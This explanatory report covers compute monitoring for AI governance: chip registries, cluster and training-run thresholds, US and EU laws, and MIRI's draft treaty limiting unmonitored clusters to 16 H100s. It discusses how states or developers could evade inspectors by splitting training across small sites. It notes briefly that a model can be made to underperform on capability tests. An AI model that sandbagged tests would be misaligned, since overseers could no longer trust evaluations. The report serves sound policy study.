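# Compute monitoring for AI: which chips to cover, how many, and at what cost

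## What a compute monitoring regime is and how compute is measured

A compute monitoring regime is a set of rules and checks that an authority uses to find out who holds the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), where those chips are and, in some designs, what their owners do with them. The authority might be a national regulator, an export-control office or an international inspectorate. "Compute" means computing power. Developers train a large AI model on specialised processors, which process enormous amounts of text, images or other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. The same kinds of processor then run the trained model to answer people's questions and carry out their tasks, which is called inference.

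Governments have put parts of a compute monitoring regime in place through export controls on advanced chips and reporting rules for very large training runs. The more ambitious designs are still proposals, and they differ mainly in which chips they cover and how many someone may own before the rules apply.

### Why chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle try to track any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, makes the standard argument for tracking chips. It starts from the fact that more compute has reliably given developers better models, which is why they kept paying for it. The compute used in notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor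 of 350 million over thirteen years. The paper then argues that compute is practical to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips, the usual unit of comparison in this literature), which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Smaller collections are easier to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they think that is too little to reveal a secret site. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that argues for an international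 halt to frontier AI development. An owner can also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images can't show what the machines inside are computing.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Most AI developers rent their chips over the internet, so in practice the cloud company can refuse them access. Data and algorithms can't be controlled this way once they are published, because every reader can easily pass on a copy. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

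Inspectors can also count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and connection rate. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, depend on the field and favour older researchers.

The supply-chain figures in Sastry and colleagues date from about 2020 to 2023 and are best treated as historical. The Taiwanese company TSMC then held around 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC depended. An authority can therefore start tracking new chips at a small number of factories. This concentration is probably the property most likely to change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, warns that countries could eventually build their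 own chip industries, and that compute is a useful point of control now but may not remain one.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

"Monitoring compute" can mean watching any of three things.

To monitor chips, an authority keeps a chip registry, a record of who owns each covered chip, and updates it at every sale, transfer and disposal. Inspectors can visit to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, location verification, in which the chip responds to signals from servers around the world and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. With these methods, the authority can learn who could do large-scale AI work, but not whether they are doing it.

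A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) needs a stricter definition. It covers any set of AI chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they share work over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore count as a covered cluster if they were in the same building, even if they weren't connected.

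A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's internal numbers. An authority learns of it from the developer, from the cloud company, or by checking what the chips have been doing. Its size is the total number of operations, but there is no agreed standard for which operations to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article that the Institute for Law & AI republished, most estimates count only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from its large general dataset. They leave out earlier test runs and any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the two methods can give different totals for the same model.

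Rules on chips and clusters can help enforce a rule on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban training above a certain size, but an inspector cannot see a run from outside the building. Their proposal therefore also limits unmonitored clusters to a size at which a forbidden run would take impractically long. For monitored clusters, Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which the data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors verify samples of the log, and the operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

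### What a designer has to decide

A monitoring regime must first specify which kinds of chip it covers, which is difficult because no sharp line separates AI chips from other fast processors. It must also set the minimum number of chips that triggers monitoring. Scher and Thiergart consider thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and conclude that nobody can settle the choice conclusively on present information. They write that monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if things develop favourably, but they expect that authorities will have to monitor much more than that, especially as time passes.

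The relevant quantity of compute depends on which activities the regime is meant to catch. Pre-training usually takes the most compute. Post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, has usually taken much less, and a single act of inference takes very little. Small models can run on a laptop, so a regime meant to catch every use of them would have to monitor personal computers. But the total inference compute of a popular service, across all users, can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

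The designer of a monitoring regime also has to specify what coverage entails. Barnett and Scher suggest four levels: no monitoring, monitoring without restrictions, monitoring with some restrictions, and prohibition. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines several levels. Developers may freely do training runs below 10^22 operations, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are prohibited unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception.

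The last part of a monitoring regime is the response to a breach. Barnett and Scher propose a second round of checks if the first raises an alarm. These would be slower and more expensive but more reliable, and inspectors might visit the site or go through the logs. Under the draft treaty, a state that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must stop and report it. The treaty proposal also includes sanctions and visa bans for states that will not cooperate and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project.

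### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations used in a task to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A training-compute threshold is set in FLOP, which measures the size of a training run, while a cluster threshold can be set in FLOP/s, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

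Because such figures are unwieldy, many authors count in H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip can process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, so a speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format.

US export rules deal with this through total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 that gives 990 x 16 = 15,840. (With the unrounded speed it is 15,824, the figure in the draft treaty.) A chip that handles 8-bit numbers at exactly twice the speed gets the same score. The official formula looks slightly different:

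TPP = 2 x MacTOPS x bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations.

TPP adds up across chips, so officials can use it to limit quantities as well as to classify chips. *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a rule from the US export-control agency BIS in a text last updated in February 2025, allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Applicants for an ordinary licence had to state the total TPP of the AI chips they wanted to ship, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules.

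Memory and interconnect bandwidth matter as well as processing speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory mounted beside the processor, in the same package, and it limits how large a model the chip can hold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so one chip can hold at most 40 billion of a model's internal numbers, and fewer in training, when it must also store intermediate results. Larger models have to be spread over many chips, which must then exchange data constantly. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data that chips or sites can exchange per second. At 25 gigabits per second, the limit in the draft treaty, copying the full memory of one H100 takes about 26 seconds. Scher and colleagues chose that limit because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They regard processing speed as the most relevant measure of a chip and added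 a memory limit mainly to make it harder to split a forbidden run over many small clusters.

### From chips to training runs

One formula connects the speed of a cluster to the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips x peak speed per chip x utilisation x time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

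A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs of that size to the government. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is 990 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 x 10^14 per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.4 x 10^21 operations, and dividing 10^26 by that figure gives the number of chips.

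The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 23,000 chips are enough. If the training time changes instead, a developer needs only 8,000 chips to finish in a year, but 97,000 to finish in 30 days. Training in 8-bit numbers on a chip that processes them twice as fast would halve all of these figures, if the law counts every operation equally.

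| Number of H100s | Peak speed (FLOP/s, 16-bit) | TPP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 x 10^14 | 15,840 | 8,000 years |
| 16 | 1.6 x 10^16 | 253,000 | 500 years |
| 1,700 | 1.7 x 10^18 | 26.9 million | 4.7 years |
| 29,000 | 2.9 x 10^19 | 459 million | 100 days |

The same arithmetic explains the draft treaty's low cap. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring begins. The cap therefore does much more to stop banned runs than to catch those that only need approval.

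### Two trends and four positions

Two trends, algorithmic progress and distributed training, could make these calculations unreliable. Algorithmic progress means improved methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Distributed training means developers train one model on chips at several sites.

The four positions on coverage differ largely in how much weight they give these trends. Some authors would monitor only the largest clusters and training runs. Others would also have the owners of small clusters register, down to a few dozen chips or fewer. A third group wants to track every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Sceptics would look for ways to govern AI that don't rely on compute at all.

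## The case for covering only the largest clusters and training runs

People who want to cover only the largest clusters and training runs argue that a regulator with limited resources has to start somewhere, and that the amount of compute is the best available guide to where. They don't claim that everything below the threshold is safe.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest version of the argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They ask how a regulator can pick out the few general-purpose models that deserve a close look. The test has to be cheap and give an early answer, because the expensive examination comes afterwards.

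They argue that models trained with more compute can do more damage. Such models make smaller errors on data they have not seen before, and researchers have measured how regularly the error shrinks as compute grows (they call these regularities scaling laws). Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it for more purposes and more people come to depend on it.

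None of these links is tight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, for example, that the smaller models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and that the ability then appeared rather suddenly at about 2 x 10^22 operations. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept these limits and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But sudden jumps also give regulators a reason to examine the largest models most closely, since nobody can say in advance what a model bigger than any before it will be able to do.

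Compute is a crude measure, but its convenience makes up for that. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the run. A cloud company can check it against its own usage records without seeing the model or the data. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model.

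Tests of what a model can do are closer to what regulators care about than compute is, but they are less practical. Nobody can run them until the model exists. Testers disagree about methods, and a failure to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to choose which models to test, then using the test results to set the precautions the developer must take. They point to similar filters elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a user count doesn't measure harm either.

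A high compute threshold leaves universities and start-ups alone, because few organisations can afford training runs above it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They describe their rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour as optimistic, and the utilisation they assume looks optimistic too. At 40% utilisation, the larger run would cost about $126 million. Staff and experiments add to these costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and it took only about a fifth of 10^26 operations.

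That protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for the processors used in machine learning. At that rate, the price of a given training run falls to a tenth in about seven years, and a fixed threshold that once covered only giant companies begins to cover ordinary ones.

### Why inspectors would leave small clusters alone

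Heim and Koessler were thinking mainly of domestic regulators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar scope for a harder problem, how states that don't trust each other can check that the other side is keeping an agreement. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been formally peer reviewed. Heim is one of its authors, so the two papers are not independent.

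Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute use, which they define as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. A cluster counts as large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of such chips and one entity controls it, even if the chips are spread across many sites. They deliberately leave the number vague because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time, so a precise figure would suggest a natural boundary where there is none. They add that a much higher threshold, of hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical because leading developers were already working near that scale in early 2025.

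Under their scheme, owners of large clusters would declare what they hold and what they use it for. Inspectors would then check four things:

- whether the declared work really took place
- whether it complied with the rules
- whether the declared chips did any other large-scale work
- whether anyone has large clusters that they did not declare

Those monitoring compute could use security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They could also rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

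One reason to cover only large clusters is that it is less intrusive. If inspectors had to account for tens of AI chips, they would also have to watch for people assembling gaming processors, because 100 of those match about 33 H100s. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in a high threshold because it gives governments less excuse to inspect small users' machines.

The other reason is measurement error. Inspectors who know how much electricity a data centre has used can estimate how much computing its chips did and compare that with the declared work, but the estimate will be somewhat inaccurate. Suppose, as an illustration, that a state has declared a million chips and that inspectors can account for their work to within 2%. The inspectors could then fail to detect undeclared work equal to 20,000 chips running full time. They could enforce a ban on secret projects with 100,000 chips, but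 not on those with 1,000. Baker and colleagues conclude that what inspectors can verify depends on a project's share of all AI compute as well as on its absolute size. Whistleblower programmes are also weaker against small projects, which involve fewer people who might talk.

This argument rests on what inspectors can see, so the line would have to rise with the world's stock of chips, whether or not small projects had become safer. If the state in the example came to own ten million chips and the error stayed at 2%, the number that could go missing would grow to 200,000. Better instruments could make it unnecessary to keep raising the line. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and traffic readers might one day verify even small uses of a leading model, because these would show what the chips compute instead of estimating a total. But they expect that a determined state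 could get round both until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

### The thresholds that have been law

Four legal instruments in the United States and Europe have used compute thresholds. Only one required anyone to report hardware, and it is no longer in force.

| Law | In force | Threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 operations for a training run (10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences); 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Developers tell the government about training plans, security measures and safety-test results; cluster owners report what they have | Yes, owners report large clusters |
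| EU AI Act | Since August 2024 | 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No reporting of chips, but developers must secure the model's physical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, including later training | Publish safety information, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
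| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations, including later training | Publish safety information, report incidents, file a disclosure statement | No |

The executive order's cluster rule applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, whatever they used it for. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules under the order in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office, leaving the future of the proposed rules uncertain.

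In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. Heim and Koessler consider this approach close to the filter they recommend.

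California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the statute's definitions on the legal website Counsel Stack. The act requires developers to produce safety frameworks and set up internal governance, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. Its one provision about hardware, which is unrelated to monitoring, establishes CalCompute, a public cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

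New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the law's earlier text and replaces it with definitions close to California's. The earlier text defined a large developer by compute, but the amendment uses the $500 million revenue threshold instead, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

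Under the final text, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not the number or location of its chips. A firm that only rents chips to developers doesn't meet the definition of a developer.

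Both state laws could also be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as possible prime targets for a federal challenge, and President Trump's national policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

The three remaining laws also depart from Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training. Heim and Koessler gave that advice because later training usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of among big models) and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a burden. The EU counts later training as well, and California and New York follow it. That is probably the safer choice, since Heim and Koessler's reasoning no longer holds if developers start to spend a large part of their compute after pre-training.

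### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

The executive order set its cluster threshold by theoretical maximum speed, in "integer or floating-point operations" per second, but did not specify how many bits each number should have. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, which doubles the figure again by counting operations that the chip can skip when half of the numbers in each small group are zero.

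| Speed counted | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 x 10^15 | 100,000 | 125 megawatts |
| 8-bit | 1.98 x 10^15 | 50,000 | 63 megawatts |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 x 10^15 | 25,000 | 31 megawatts |

The power figures scale up the estimate by Sastry and colleagues and leave out cooling and networking.

A cluster of 29,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, so it could train a model that the same order required its developer to report. By the 16-bit count, the cluster has less than a third of the speed at which the hardware rule applied. The sparse count is four times higher, which puts the cluster above that threshold. The owner would therefore have had to report the cluster only if the government used the sparse count. Otherwise the government would have learned only about the run, later,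 from the developer.

Drafters can avoid most of this by naming a number format and excluding sparse figures. They could also set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), which is the same for an H100 at 16 bits as at 8 bits. A threshold of 100,000 H100s would be about 1.6 billion TPP.

### How much the thresholds catch

Heim and Koessler counted the models above each threshold in July 2024, though their counts are now out of date. No developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above it too.

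A firm count for 2026 is hard to give because many developers don't publish their training compute and the number of clusters above 10^20 depends on which speed one uses, but the trend is upward. Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and reported growth of about four times a year. Two more years of that growth would put the range at roughly 2 x 10^26 to 2 x 10^27, above every threshold in the table of laws. A developer with 100,000 H100s, about the scale that Baker and colleagues reported for early 2025, can reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

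A fixed threshold that starts above all existing models thus ends up below the leading ones. Regulators who want to cover only the largest runs have to keep raising it. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and the AI Act gives the Commission the same task. Heim and Koessler suggest instead a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest model trained so far.

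### Smaller dangerous projects

Critics object that a high compute threshold misses dangerous projects that use little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which itself favours thresholds, gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers set to search for the most poisonous molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Specialised models of this kind can need far less compute than a large language model.

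General-purpose models can also fall below the threshold. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and developers can improve a finished model by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A group that obtains someone else's advanced model doesn't have to train anything, and Baker and colleagues concede that such a model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. *California SB 53* (2025), from ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws, includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

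Part of the reply is that compute thresholds were never meant to be the only basis for regulating AI. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules, including those on discrimination, copyright and liability, should not depend on compute. For specialised models, a government can set a separate, lower threshold, as the executive order did at 10^23 operations for biology. Heim and Koessler aren't sure this works. Researchers know little about how the abilities of biological tools grow with compute. These tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many harmless users.

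Lowering the general threshold raises the same difficulty. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The article argues that the smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks and did not justify the burden on developers and regulators. Like Heim and Koessler, it would instead accept a safety margin, with a threshold perhaps ten times lower than present abilities alone would suggest, to allow for later improvements to a finished model.

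The most important reply is that covering large projects gives the authority time to prepare for small ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can permanently prevent a given ability from spreading, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. They want states to oversee the most advanced systems so that people understand each new ability, and can use it for defence, before small groups have it. On this view, a small project usually repeats what a large one did some years earlier.

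This argument is persuasive for abilities that appear first in the largest models, provided that governments use the interval to build defences. It doesn't help with a tool like MegaSyn, which didn't depend on a larger system appearing first. The argument also suits a reporting law much better than a ban. A regulator who collects reports from the ten largest developers learns a lot even if an eleventh stays hidden, but a single hidden run can defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system. Scher and colleagues have that kind of treaty in mind, so they would cap unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s rather than thousands.

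## The case for registering small clusters as well

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team released a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which it has since revised. The draft would require states to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can reach it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. At 16-bit precision, the treaty's threshold is about 6,000 times lower than the hardware threshold in the revoked US executive order.

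### Why the aim calls for a low line

The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that experts disagree widely about the danger. Readers who think the danger is small will see little reason for most of the treaty's requirements.

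Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, which is a problem for anyone who accepts that it would be dangerous. Scaling laws don't provide the answer, because they predict how far a model's error will fall but not which abilities it will gain, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Testing a model after it is trained may be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

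Scher and colleagues also reject the idea, implied by Baker and colleagues' point about measurement error, that the threshold can rise as the world's stock of chips grows. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 20,000 chips are enough to build the forbidden system, leaving that many unmonitored is dangerous even if they are only 2% of a world stock of one million.

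### The limits on training

The treaty would be led by the United States and China, each with a veto on its executive council. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and apply these limits:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
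| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The general ban starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI, and developers have done larger runs many times. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 x 10^24 operations.

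MIRI doesn't consider the models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. It would still set the limit at 10^24 operations, below the compute used to train them, because better algorithms will make a run of that size more productive by the time a treaty takes effect, which it imagined would be a year or two away. MIRI admits it is gambling that this limit will be too low to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available then.

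The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many developers have published their models' weights (the internal numbers set during training), so no treaty can take those models back. People could go on using them, but any further training would count as post-training and be limited to 10^23 operations.

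In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and estimate the size of the run. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause. This band also gives early warning that algorithms have improved. If models of this size begin to show new abilities, the technical body can lower the limits.

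The draft would restrict research into more efficient training, distributed training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. Without the restriction, advances in these areas would keep shrinking the size of cluster that authorities have to monitor until it included home computers.

### What counts as a covered cluster

In the draft, a "covered chip cluster" is a cluster that falls under the rules. The definition sets a minimum size and specifies which chips count as part of the same cluster.

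Inspectors measure the size of a set of chips by adding up the chips' speeds. The treaty covers any set that exceeds 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 253,184 in total processing performance (TPP). The current text also covers any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Some descriptions of the treaty give the speed limit as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 253,440 TPP, because the first version rounded the H100's speed up to 990 trillion.

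The limit is 16 chips only if they are H100s. Eight chips twice as fast would reach it, and a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia server, exceeds it. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a room of roughly 50 to 160 PCs could also exceed the limit if their processors counted as AI chips. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex not yet written.

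Chips belong to the same set if any of three conditions holds:

- They are in the same place, even if no cable connects them. Otherwise an owner could join them up after the inspectors had left.
- The connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Two labs with ten H100s each would form a covered cluster if a 100-gigabit line joined them.
- They work together over a network. This condition has no minimum speed, so it includes distributed training.

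Owners of smaller sets of chips are allowed to keep them outside the monitored sites, but not to pool them into a covered cluster, rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training.

### The memory limit

The third condition forbids distributed training on unregistered chips but doesn't help anyone detect it. An evader could secretly buy thousands of chips and spread them over small sites, each within the limit. An inspector who found one site would see a legal set of chips, and the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

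MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) attempts to measure this risk. A researcher on the team reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to larger networks. The team then added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which is the combined memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

When the definition limited only speed, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and so fit a larger model at each site. For example, it allowed an unregistered site to hold 16 chips as fast as an H100 but with 160 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,560 gigabytes in total. The new definition, which also limits memory, allows eight. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.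 The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who visited them might reveal the operation.

MIRI says that registering small clusters closes the loophole, but a network of smaller sites would remain possible, so the rule only narrows it. The estimates also come from a simulation of networks larger than any developers had tried. A government might well accept double the cost. The number of sites is probably a better deterrent than the cost, because finding one site can lead inspectors to the rest.

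### Sixteen chips and five years

The size of the permitted cluster follows from the limit on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 x 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so they would take about five years to reach the banned total of 10^24 operations, or half as long with 8-bit numbers. The treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so switching to them saves an evader time but doesn't allow more operations within the limit.

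Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. MIRI points out that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected. Larger clusters would shorten it quickly:

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit | Time to 5 x 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1,250 years |
| 64 | 15 months | 7.5 months | 310 years |
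| 100 | 10 months | 5 months | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 15 days | 20 years |

All times assume 40% utilisation. The last column uses an estimate of the largest training runs at the time of the proposal. An obvious objection is that a cluster of 16 H100s should not have to be registered, because it would need more than a thousand years to match a leading model, and the leading models have not caused a catastrophe. One reader who raised this objection suggested a limit of 64 H100s. On his assumptions (16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation), that many would still need about 50 years to match a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

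A member of the team replied that the treaty bans runs of 10^24 operations, which are 500 times smaller than the frontier run in the objection. An unregistered cluster of 64 H100s could finish a banned run in just over a year, or in under eight months with 8-bit numbers.

This reply shows that 16 is a reasonable match for 10^24, but not whether 10^24 is the right place for the ban, which depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the reader's tenfold allowance would last just over two years. It would last much longer if the restrictions on research worked, and a limit of 64 would then look defensible, but if they failed, even 16 would soon be too many. The draft therefore allows the head of the technical body to change the limits immediately for 30 days, after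 which the United States and China must agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit.

### Finding and moving the chips

The treaty gives each state 120 days to find all its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. The register must include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and serial numbers where available. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give two weeks' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction, since someone might repair it and use it in secret.

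Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, as long as their operators install monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments could offer subsidised electricity as an incentive, or buy the chips.

An appendix sets out how long Scher and colleagues expect the search to take:

| Time after the treaty starts | Clusters that authorities have found |
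|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

The two-year estimate for the smallest clusters conflicts with the treaty's own 120-day deadline, and the estimate is more believable. Even the early dates depend on authorities already tracking clusters above 1,000 before the treaty begins. It makes sense to start with the largest clusters because a small number of sites hold most of the world's AI chips and the largest clusters can reach the banned total fastest. But searching in stages gives states more time to hide chips.

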